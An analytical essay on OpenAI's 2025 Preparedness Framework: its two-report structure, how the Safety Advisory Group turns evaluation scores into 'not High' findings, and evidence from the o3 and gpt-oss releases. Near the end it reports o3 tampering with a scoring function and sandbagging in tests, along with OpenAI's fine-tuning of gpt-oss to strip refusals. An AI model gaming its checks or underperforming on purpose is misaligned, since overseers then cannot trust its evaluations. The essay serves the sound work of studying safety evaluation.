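# Capabilities Reports, Safeguards Reports and Safety Advisory Group review in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework

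## Why OpenAI divided the risk argument into two reports

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for identifying AI capabilities that could cause severe harm and deciding what protections a model needs before release. OpenAI published a beta version in December 2023. Version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), followed on 15 April 2025 and changed how the company argues that a release is safe. Staff now write a Capabilities Report on how dangerous the model's abilities are and, if those abilities pass a set level, a Safeguards Report on the protections around the model. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of senior staff, reviews both reports and advises the company's leadership.

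OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" under the framework if it kills or seriously injures people in the thousands, or if its economic cost reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles smaller harms, which make up most of what goes wrong with a chatbot, under its other safety policies.

OpenAI measures each covered model in three areas, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with biological or chemical capability could help someone make a weapon, and one with cybersecurity capability could help someone attack computer systems. AI self-improvement is a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable. An area must meet five criteria to be tracked. There must be a plausible causal path to harm, evaluators must be able to measure the capability, and the harm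 must be severe as defined above, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is new if nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021. Persuasion, which OpenAI tracked in 2023, did not meet these criteria, and OpenAI removed it from the framework. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons, long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of Research Categories, which it promises to study but for which it sets no thresholds.

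Each Tracked Category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, while a model at Critical opens a new route with no ready precedent. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches High if it gives someone with only a basic technical background real help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, describes such a model as able to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with no person guiding each step. Adequate safeguards must be in place before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had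 specified those safeguards.

### Scores before and after mitigation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) put the whole argument for release in one document, a Scorecard. It covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each category received two scores, each low, medium, high or critical. For the pre-mitigation score, staff were to test the model without protections, using tailored prompts and versions fine-tuned (trained further) for the relevant kind of misuse. They were then to repeat the evaluations with the model's safety measures added to get the post-mitigation score.

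OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or below. The company used the pre-mitigation score to guide how heavily it protected the model against theft and how much work it put into mitigations.

OpenAI included a made-up Scorecard to show how this would look. Its autonomy entry describes a model that, with some help, completes a share of the freelance jobs on Fiverr, an online marketplace. After mitigation, that share drops to zero and the autonomy rating falls from medium to low. OpenAI published a real Scorecard in o3-mini's system card, the public document on the model's tests and safeguards. It rated o3-mini medium in three categories and low in cybersecurity, and included the release rule alongside the ratings. The rule still applied in February 2025, when OpenAI (2025) repeated it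 in an update on its voluntary commitments. The update listed refusals first among deployment mitigations, ahead of usage monitoring and enforcement.

### What a refusal leaves open

Two months later, OpenAI dropped the method. In the change log of the 2025 framework, it calls re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model a "flawed" approach. It doesn't explain why there, but the reason is fairly clear from other parts of the document.

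Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 hard questions on laboratory virology with its refusals switched off, but after safety training answers 5 and declines the rest (the numbers are invented). Under the 2023 method, this drop might well move the model's rating from high to medium. But the model still has the knowledge, and a user who finds one phrasing that gets past the refusals may recover most of the 80 answers. The score of 5 measures what people get when they ask plainly, and someone who wants a weapon will try other approaches too.

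OpenAI's 2025 instructions for capability testing fit this reading. Evaluators should try to approximate everything that the adversary in the threat model could extract, so they test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, using its strongest settings and the best available supporting software. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights (the numbers set by training, which anyone who has them can retrain), evaluators should also fine-tune the model as an attacker would. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities. Because even a one-off test without refusals may understate the danger, evaluators would learn little about it by testing a model that still refused.

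Refusals still count in the new framework, but as a safeguard whose strength has to be tested. To argue that malicious users cannot get dangerous help, OpenAI now has to claim both that the model refuses and that it withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer despite its training. One proposed test measures how often expert attackers succeed for a given amount of effort, which is quite different from scoring the model on a set of virology questions.

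The 2023 framework's tests of mitigated models had some value. OpenAI asked evaluators to look for the "worst known case" in these models as well, and a team that took this seriously would have tried jailbreaks. Repeating a capability test also reveals more when a mitigation erases knowledge from the model than when it makes the model refuse. But the result was still one level on one scale, and capability tests cannot measure some protections. OpenAI's 2023 list of mitigations included restricting a model to trusted users and alerting distribution partners. The company even suggested that restricting a high-risk model to trusted parties might bring it back to medium, though the model would answer every test question exactly as before.

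The old post-mitigation score mixed up what a model can do with how likely someone is to do harm with it. OpenAI separates the two in its 2025 change log and says that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. The company therefore needs one body of evidence about the model's capabilities and another about the safeguards.

### From inability to safeguards

Timing was another reason for the division. OpenAI writes in the framework that, up to April 2025, it was confident its models were safe to deploy because, even without safeguards, they were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. This is an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. For example, if a model gives a novice no more help with a pathogen than a 2021 search engine would, the argument holds however easily users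 can get around the model's refusals.

The argument is attractive because it needs no assumptions about attackers, monitors or account bans. It also expires. OpenAI said in the same passage that it was on the cusp of systems that could create meaningful risk of severe harm, and from then on a release would have to rest on protections. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that came with the new version, describes the Capabilities Report as the old Scorecard under a new name and the Safeguards Report as the addition. (Strictly, the Capabilities Report inherits only the pre-mitigation half of the Scorecard.)

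A Capabilities Report that finds a model below High is in effect an inability argument, and it can justify release by itself. For a model at High or above, the case for release depends mainly on the Safeguards Report, and the two reports together begin to resemble what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The operator of a nuclear reactor might argue, for instance, that the core will stay cool through a power cut because either of two independent backup pumps can cool it alone, and attach the test records of both pumps. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

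Other developers' work influenced OpenAI's two-report design. In a footnote to a remark about learning from industry peers, OpenAI notes in the 2025 framework that its adoption of the two reports "parallels" the then-current update of the Responsible Scaling Policy from Anthropic, a rival developer.

### The end of "low" and "medium"

OpenAI removed the bottom half of the scale, "low" and "medium", along with the post-mitigation score. It said that these levels were not operationally involved in its preparedness work. This makes more sense as a claim about the line between low and medium, since a model on either side of it could be released. It is harder to square with the role of "medium" as the highest level at which release was allowed. The line between medium and high did matter for release, and it remains as the High threshold, although OpenAI reworded the definitions of the levels above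 it.

Outsiders still lost some information. The o3-mini Scorecard showed that the model was at the limit for release in three categories and one level below it in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 scheme, a model at either level is classified only as not High, and readers have to work out from the individual test results how close it came to High.

The larger loss may be the "Medium or below" rule. It was a poor measure of safety, but anyone with the Scorecard could check whether OpenAI had followed it. OpenAI now requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but does not define that phrase with a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, finds the new structure more sensible about how evaluations and mitigations fit together. But it objects that the sections on safeguards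 generally give no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection seems right about the framework's text, though how much it matters depends on what OpenAI puts into the reports.

### The process from model to publication

In outline, the 2025 process runs as follows.

1. OpenAI establishes that a planned deployment falls under the framework. Every frontier model meant for outside release does. So does an agentic system (one that carries out tasks through a series of actions) that substantially advances the frontier, even if only employees will use it, and so does an existing model under significantly new conditions, such as a release of its weights.
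2. Staff run the Scalable Evaluations, automated tests that serve as proxies for the capability thresholds. For each test OpenAI has fixed an indicative threshold in advance, a score that signals that the model may have crossed the real one.
3. Staff compile the results, with notes on how to read them, into the Capabilities Report and submit it to SAG.
4. SAG finds that the model has crossed a threshold, or that it has not, or asks for a Deep Dive, which means slower evidence such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help.
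5. If the finding is High or Critical, staff prepare a Safeguards Report, which matches each route to severe harm with protections and estimates the residual risk, the risk that remains once those protections are counted.
6. SAG judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and recommends deployment, further testing of the safeguards, or stronger protections and different terms of release.
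7. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, takes the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee of the board oversees it.
8. For major deployments OpenAI publishes its test results and its reasoning, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. If the model is beyond High, it adds information about the safeguards.

The steps do not always run in order. A Deep Dive leads back to step 4, and a request for better safeguards leads back to step 5. OpenAI also says it will start work on safeguards before any formal finding if a model appears likely to cross a threshold. For a Critical model, it cannot wait until release is near to carry out steps 5 and 6.

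One Safeguards Report can support several later releases, because the framework applies when a deployment might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. OpenAI expects that most deployments may need few safeguards beyond those already in place. Reusing a report depends heavily on the judgment that the new model is similar enough to the old one.

OpenAI has since added to this process. In May 2026, when it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices line up with Californian and European rules, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, after its own agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI promised to revise the framework and admitted that it needed an approach that extends beyond it (*Pacing model development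 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review at each stage from training to outside release and lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced. SAG and the board committee remain, but OpenAI now writes that its determinations "may" go to SAG, whereas in the 2025 text SAG reviews every deployment in scope.

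## How the Capabilities Report turns test results into a threshold finding

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires a Capabilities Report for every frontier model before outside release. It requires one for incremental updates and distilled models (usually smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) only if their capability has risen significantly and unexpectedly. This rule is somewhat circular, since the surest way to notice an unexpected rise is to run the tests. The Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases. OpenAI can also start this process for a model during training if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

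### The tests and the report

Every covered model goes through the full set of Scalable Evaluations. These tests are automated, so staff can repeat them for each release, and OpenAI says it relies on them because it is releasing models faster. The system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a 2026 model, lists four biology test suites, including one on virology troubleshooting and one on tacit knowledge. For cybersecurity, it lists capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a practice system.

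Each of these suites is a proxy. It uses tasks that staff can test safely, instead of having a model make a pathogen or attack a power grid, and its scores should rise and fall with the dangerous ability. In 2025, OpenAI described biology tests that covered five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The tests measured whether a model gave useful information and whether it could work directly with tools, for instance to order precursor materials online.

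Suppose the indicative threshold on a set of laboratory questions is 60% (an invented figure). Only a score above that suggests that a model may have reached High. But High is defined by what the model can do in the world, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Most of the difficulty in a Capabilities Report is in judging from the score whether a model has such a capability.

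OpenAI only requires the report to include the results of the Scalable Evaluations and any noteworthy observations that should affect how SAG interprets them. For example, staff might note that some questions had leaked into the training data, or that the test software crashed in a tenth of the runs. They do not have to argue that the tests were the right ones or estimate how likely the scores are to be misleading.

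*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a full inability argument would contain for cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into smaller claims, until each is specific enough for a piece of evidence to support it. It also lists "defeaters", reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence. A Capabilities Report could contain all of this, but OpenAI's rules do not require it.

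The report also does not have to include a Deep Dive. OpenAI calls Deep Dives "periodic" but sets no interval. It promises to use outside evaluators, but only when they are available and using them is feasible.

### SAG's three options

If SAG finds that the model has crossed the threshold, it recommends safeguards, unless they are already in place. If SAG finds that the model has not crossed it, SAG can recommend taking no further action. SAG can also postpone the finding and ask for a Deep Dive. Test scores inform the finding, but OpenAI says it also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

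If a model scores below the indicative thresholds, SAG may find that it is not High without ordering a Deep Dive or seeking an outside opinion. Scores above the thresholds have no automatic effect. SAG may find that the model is High, or it may order a Deep Dive and then decide that the model is not. Even when scores suggest that a model may be at or near Critical, SAG decides whether to order a Deep Dive.

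OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. For example, a model that cannot work out why a routine laboratory protocol failed probably cannot coach a novice through a weapons project, but one that passes this test may still lack much of what the project needs.

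This reasoning works only if the test is clearly easier than the harmful task. If the test is harder in some respect, a model can fail it and still be dangerous. OpenAI does not require staff to show that a test is clearly easier than the harmful task.

A miss also has much worse consequences than a false alarm. A false alarm leads OpenAI to spend time on a study, or on safeguards that it did not need, while a miss leads it to release a High model without the safeguards that High requires. Yet SAG can accept a low score, the result that leads to a miss, without further work.

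The framework does not explain how SAG should weigh mixed results, such as a model scoring above the indicative threshold on one biology suite and below it on the other three. The "not crossed" option applies if "the scalable evaluations did not cross their indicative thresholds", which most naturally means that none of them did.

In practice, OpenAI has also made precautionary findings, which are not among the three options in the 2025 framework, though the wording there leaves room for others. The GPT-5 system card says that OpenAI was treating one version of the model as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. By May 2026, OpenAI was describing the practice of treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were as an example of a safety margin. This makes the leniency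 towards low scores less worrying. But OpenAI was describing what it had done in some cases. It did not commit to doing the same whenever doubt remains, or say how much doubt would lead it to do so.

### The argument for "not High"

Suppose a model has scored below the indicative threshold on every test in a category. To conclude that it is not High, SAG needs five premises:

1. The threat model names the right capability.
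2. The proxy tests track that capability.
3. The indicative threshold is set at the right score, one that any High model would reach.
4. The tested model showed its full ability.
5. No contrary evidence outweighs the scores.

OpenAI does not set out the argument this way, but a "not crossed" finding that relies on low scores depends on all five. If one of them is false, the model may still be harmless, but the scores no longer show that it is.

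A threat model describes who could cause severe harm with a capability, and how. OpenAI requires one for each Tracked Category, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has to approve it. OpenAI takes outside advice "where appropriate", but it does not have to show that it has found all the important paths to severe harm, so whether it has is a matter of judgment.

Goemans and colleagues ask developers to justify their choice of scenarios, for instance by having outsiders validate it. Each of their scenarios combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who looks for security flaws in critical national infrastructure. They start with the scenarios that require the least sophisticated abilities, reasoning that a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern in others.

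OpenAI's High threshold in biology, which concerns novices and known threats, seems to follow similar reasoning. However, a model that helped a trained biologist make a known pathogen much faster would meet neither the definition of High nor that of Critical, which concerns novel agents or work that the model completes without human intervention. Such a model might still fail to help novices, because an expert may be able to use patchy answers that would leave a novice stuck. OpenAI could reply that a trained biologist can already make the pathogen without AI, and that the framework is only meant for new harms. That reply is reasonable if the help makes little difference to how many experts would succeed.

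OpenAI promises "science-backed" proxy tests and Deep Dives to validate them, so it asks for some evidence that the tests track the capability. But it does not require a validation before each "not High" finding, and SAG has to judge whether an earlier validation still applies to a new model. The link between the tests and the capability is even weaker for chemical weapons. OpenAI prioritizes biology tests and uses them as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category, so a finding about chemical weapons can rest on questions about biology.

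*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a LessWrong critique of one of OpenAI's system cards, asks whether a test called ProtocolQA is clearly easier than helping a novice. ProtocolQA is a multiple-choice test in which the model has to troubleshoot basic molecular biology protocols with added errors or missing details. The test isn't obviously easier, because a novice whose experiment has failed can describe what happened, try the model's suggestion and come back with the result. A model might be useful in such an exchange even if it often picks the wrong answer on the test.

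Goemans and colleagues would want experts or experiments to show that test scores predict real proficiency. They warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the system does badly, and that scores on separate tasks may miss what a system can do when it combines several abilities. They suggest outside validation of the choice of tasks as supporting evidence, but OpenAI does not require it.

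The Preparedness Framework requires only that staff choose the score for the indicative threshold in advance, so that nobody can change it after seeing the result. It does not say how staff should choose the score or who approves it, and staff could still change it between models.

An invented example shows why the choice matters. Suppose that professional virologists average 50% on a test and novices 15%, and that OpenAI sets the indicative threshold at the professionals' average. A model that scores 45% falls below the threshold, but a novice who copied its answers would triple their score. SAG has to judge whether this amounts to meaningful help with a weapon, which the 50% threshold was not designed to measure.

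Goemans and colleagues would base the threshold on human baselines. For a cyber test, evaluators would need to know how a technical non-expert and a cybersecurity apprentice perform with only internet search, and then work out which scores would translate into practical benefit. They consider experiments the best source of these baselines, but concede that volunteers may differ from real attackers in motivation and practical limits. OpenAI has no comparable requirement.

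OpenAI is most specific about the premise that tests show a model's full ability, since it tells evaluators how to approximate what an attacker could extract. It also promises to allow for abilities that the tests fail to bring out, but leaves the size of the allowance to judgment. If a model may be underperforming on purpose (sandbagging), OpenAI proposes either finding a testing method that overcomes it or using a conservative upper estimate of the true score. Goemans and colleagues would add an independent review of how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities, including transcripts of individual runs.

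**Contrary evidence.** OpenAI leaves the assessment of contrary evidence entirely to holistic judgment. Its only example of other relevant evidence is information about how robust the test methods were. SAG can choose to ask independent experts for an opinion, but OpenAI doesn't specifically assign anyone to look for reasons a "not High" finding might be wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends assigning that job to challengers inside and outside the company, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. Without such a search, the absence of contrary evidence only weakly supports the finding.

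### How much a low score should reassure

Even good tests miss some High models, and the value of a low score as evidence depends heavily on how many they miss. In a hypothetical case, SAG thinks before testing that there is a 30% chance that a new model is High. Of models that are not High, 20% score above the indicative thresholds (the false-alarm rate).

Suppose 300 of 1,000 models like this one are High, and 560 of the other 700 score below the thresholds. If the tests catch 90% of the High models, they miss 30. SAG would then see 590 low-scoring models, of which 30, or about 5%, are High. If the tests catch only 60%, they miss 120, and about 18% of the 680 low-scoring models are High.

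In symbols, let *p* be the chance of High before testing, *r* the share of High models that the tests catch, and *f* the false-alarm rate. The chance that a low-scoring model is High is then

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The starting estimate also matters. The table compares the case above with one in which SAG starts from a 60% chance, with a false-alarm rate of 20% in both.

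| Chance of High before testing | Share of High models caught | High models scoring low, per 1,000 | Other models scoring low, per 1,000 | Chance that a low-scoring model is High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 30 | 560 | 5% |
| 30% | 60% | 120 | 560 | 18% |
| 60% | 90% | 60 | 320 | 16% |
| 60% | 60% | 240 | 320 | 43% |

As models improve, SAG should start from a higher estimate of their capability, so a low score on a test suite that justified a "not High" finding for one model may not justify it for the next.

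OpenAI could catch more High models by lowering the indicative thresholds, but this would also produce more false alarms. Suppose that, with the 30% starting estimate, lowering them raised the share of High models caught from 60% to 90% but doubled the false-alarm rate to 40%. The chance that a low-scoring model is High would fall from 18% to about 7%. False alarms would rise from 140 to 280 per 1,000 models, and each might lead to a Deep Dive or unnecessary safeguards. If the harm is thousands of deaths, the extra false alarms look justified.

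A test's recall is the share of High models that it catches, and its precision is the share of flagged models that really are High. In the first row of the table, 270 High models and 140 others score above the thresholds, so precision is about 66%. OpenAI writes in the framework that it invests deeply in evaluations with "high precision and high recall", but it gives no figure for either measure for any suite. In the corresponding passage of the 2026 governance framework, OpenAI keeps the description "science-backed" but omits precision and recall.

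OpenAI probably could not have measured recall directly in April 2025. It would have needed to count how many models known to be High the tests flagged, and its position at the time was that it had no such models. GPT-5 doesn't provide a known case for biology, because OpenAI treated it as High without establishing that it was. Experiments that compare what novices achieve with and without a model could supply some of the missing evidence. They are expensive and difficult to run well, but Goemans and colleagues warn that an inability argument is less credible without reliable data of this kind.

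In the invented figures, all the tests also count as one. Low scores on four biology suites are not four separate pieces of evidence if the suites draw on similar knowledge, because a High model that scores low on one will probably score low on the others for the same reason.

### Confidence in the whole argument

The calculation assumes the error rates are known, but SAG also has to judge how confident it is in each premise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, describes confidence assessment as a characteristic feature of safety cases in safety-critical industries. OpenAI does not require a confidence assessment in a Capabilities Report.

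Barrett and colleagues tried to make such an assessment for a small part of the cyber inability template that has seven components. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. They expected this to be very hard, especially where a component depends on judgments about the future.

The same arithmetic applies to the five premises for "not High". If they are independent and SAG is 90% sure of each, it can be only about 59% sure that all five hold. To be 95% sure of all five, it would need about 99% confidence in each. The chance that the model is not High may well be greater than the chance that all five premises hold, because a model can fall short of High even when the argument for that conclusion fails. But 99% confidence is hard to justify for a premise such as "the indicative threshold is set at the right score" when there may be no human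 baseline behind that score.

Barrett and colleagues do not claim that such numbers are easy to produce or very reliable. They also point out that frontier AI has no equivalent of the aircraft software standards that define how much assurance work each level of risk requires. Developers therefore have to decide for themselves how much of this work is enough.

They suggest that the results might improve if several different lines of argument supported the same claim. A Deep Dive can provide one of those lines. If novices in a laboratory study do no better with the model than without it, that result is evidence about the model's usefulness to novices that doesn't depend on the proxy tests or on where OpenAI set the indicative thresholds. Another automated suite would share many of the weaknesses of the first four. A Deep Dive is therefore likely to add most when the case for "not High" otherwise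 rests on low scores alone, but that is also when SAG may proceed without one.

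## What published verdicts show about the evidence behind "not High"

Capabilities Reports are internal, so outsiders have to judge a "not High" finding from what OpenAI publishes alongside the model. OpenAI published enough about two 2025 findings to test most of the five premises. One finding covers o3 and o4-mini, and the other the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. For AI self-improvement, the most informative evidence comes from OpenAI's 2026 figures on how its own researchers use AI.

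### o3 and o4-mini

The first system card under Version 2 came out on 16 April 2025, a day after the framework, and covered two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reports there that SAG reviewed the evaluation results and concluded that the two models "do not reach the High threshold" in any category. The sentence appears three times, nearly unchanged, without SAG's reasoning. The card does provide the scores, some comparisons with human experts, and a short summary of each category.

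| Category | Test | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Long-form questions on creating a biological threat | Above 20% at every stage, with refusals trained away | About 20% (experts) |
| Biology | Virology troubleshooting | Above 40% | 40% (average) |
| Biology | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Below 54%; one version of o3 above 42% | 54% (expert consensus), 42% (median expert) |
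| Biology | Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Between 63% and 80% | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (expert consensus) |
| Cybersecurity | Professional capture-the-flag challenges, 12 attempts each | o3 59%, o4-mini 41% | None given |
| Cybersecurity | Two simulated network attacks | Neither model succeeded, even with hints | None given |
| Self-improvement | Reproducing code changes by OpenAI staff | o3 44%, o4-mini 39% | None given |
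| Self-improvement | PaperBench (replicating AI research papers) | o3 18%, o4-mini 24% | None given |

Whether the biology scores look reassuring depends on which experts the models are compared with. At least one version of o3 beat the typical expert on each of the four tests. The models scored below only the two higher expert baselines, 54% on ProtocolQA and 80% on tacit knowledge. OpenAI doesn't say in the card which baseline, if any, marks the High threshold.

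METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, later counted o3 as above the expert baseline on three of the four tests (METR 2025). The exception was ProtocolQA, so METR inferred that this test was especially important to whether OpenAI would rate a model High. OpenAI also had to correct ProtocolQA because, according to METR, an earlier version had overestimated performance. When OpenAI published new results in August, every model it charted, including o3, scored below both the median expert and the consensus. The correction supports SAG's finding, but SAG had reached that finding in April without the corrected results.

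The experts in these comparisons also had PhDs, while the High threshold in biology concerns novices. In its summary, OpenAI acknowledges that the models can help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but treats this risk as limited because such people already know a great deal. It adds that several tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. That may well be right, but the published scores don't show how far the models were from the High threshold.

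The cybersecurity finding follows more clearly from its evidence. OpenAI built two simulated networks, one like a small online retailer's and one deliberately easier, and asked the models to break in and reach sensitive information. Neither model succeeded unless OpenAI supplied part of the solution as code, so OpenAI concluded that they did not pose a high risk of autonomous operations. Because the attacks used known techniques, failing at them is decent evidence that a model could not carry out a harder attack alone. o4-mini came close in the easier network, where it reached every intermediate milestone without help but didn't properly carry out the final exploit.

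Outside testing also supported the "not High" verdict. Pattern Labs, a security company, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and concluded that it would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. The capture-the-flag results are harder to interpret because OpenAI says it compares such scores with thresholds under the framework but doesn't give the thresholds. It writes that neither model could "sufficiently succeed" at the professional level, but outsiders can't tell how much higher than 59% a score would have to be to count as sufficient.

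For self-improvement, OpenAI argued that the models did well only on tasks much simpler than the work of a competent research assistant. They scored nearly perfectly on coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews, which take about an hour, while real research projects take a month to more than a year. OpenAI judged that they performed poorly on more open-ended tasks. This is a sensible reason to discount the high scores, but it doesn't explain why 44% on OpenAI's own code changes counts as poor, or what score would have counted as good.

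The premise that the models showed their full ability has more published support. OpenAI tested versions that would answer unsafe requests, tried different prompts and supporting software, and described the results as lower bounds. But the same card also gives some reason to doubt the premise. METR caught o3 tampering with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs of one programming task, and warned that deliberate underperformance might not show up in the model's outputs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that o3 sometimes underperformed on purpose in one of its tests, even when the instructions gave it no goal that favored this. Neither group thought the models were likely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI doesn't say whether SAG allowed for these results when it interpreted the low scores.

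For the o3 and o4-mini finding, the public has partial evidence that the tests measure the right abilities and fairly good evidence about how OpenAI elicited those abilities. OpenAI has published its threat models only in outline. The public has to trust SAG on the choice of thresholds and the weight given to contrary evidence.

### Retraining gpt-oss as an attacker would

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, with open weights, so it could not withdraw the models afterwards or monitor their use. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model, as released, scored below the indicative thresholds for High in all three categories. Those scores alone would not have justified the release, because an attacker could retrain the model before using it.

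In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b they could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then retrained gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs.

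OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss for answering unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on a general science test held up. For biology, OpenAI also trained the model to use a web browser and gave it expert material. In early experiments, the model was weakest relative to experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained a separate version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a terminal, standard hacking tools and a browser that blocked sites containing solutions.

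The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. But the retrained model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's biology tests, by one point, and still did worse than experts at debugging protocols. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average.

The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and the model solved none of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues trace most failures to general weaknesses such as poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too soon, which training on hacking exercises is unlikely to fix. Other methods they tried, such as letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points each.

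Repeated attempts might help an attacker more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. They thought this many tries might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching a private copy of code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

This is much stronger evidence about a model's full ability than the o3 card contains, because it shows what happened when skilled people with a large budget tried to raise the scores. The researchers acknowledge that their training data included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, that their supporting tools were basic, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI did not try this for self-improvement because it judged that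 the model was far from High and that further training was unlikely to bring it much closer.

SAG reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after this retraining. The published case for that conclusion relies heavily on a comparison with o3, which SAG had found was not High. The retrained model was roughly as capable as o3 or less so.

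The inference is reasonable if the earlier finding was correct, but it depends on the unpublished thresholds behind that finding. There was also little room for error in biology. In April, OpenAI had described its models as on the cusp of High, and by July it was treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High. Some of the scores in the study had margins of error several points wide. If SAG had misclassified o3, it would probably have made the same mistake with gpt-oss.

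The study also compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi K2) and Alibaba (Qwen 3). On most biology tests, at least one rival already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, even though the researchers hadn't retrained the rivals to be dangerous. This helps show that the release would add little to what attackers could already download, but not that gpt-oss was below High, since all of these models could be High. Wallace and colleagues recognize that relying on such comparisons is dangerous, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually take open models past the threshold.

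### What the reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the retraining method. OpenAI later said it had not asked them to repeat the work because the fine-tuning required so many resources. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, and had one hour to question the researchers. The draft contained preliminary results for o4-mini, and METR's transcripts also came from that model.

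OpenAI would consider METR's recommendations only if it could carry them out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says the approval process didn't change its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

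The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked highly urgent. The changes improved the evidence. Among other changes, OpenAI added training data on protocol errors, separated failures caused by refusals from failures of ability, and reported how scores changed with more attempts. It also built a new test, TroubleshootingBench, from laboratory protocols that could not be found online.

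OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. The first was to let the model make several attempts on every test and pick the best, which OpenAI expected to add little. The second was a comparison that would fill gaps left by closed models' refusals with answers from open models. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its harmless test questions, so the comparison would reveal little about truly malicious requests. The third was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it is an imperfect measure of real troubleshooting. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it gave a safety signal no other test did, and said broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.

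METR's most consequential request was that OpenAI state clearly which criteria would make a model High, such as the expert baselines it would have to exceed, and justify them. OpenAI lists clarifying its criteria among the recommendations it implemented, but METR considers its request only partly addressed. After METR raised the request again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them.

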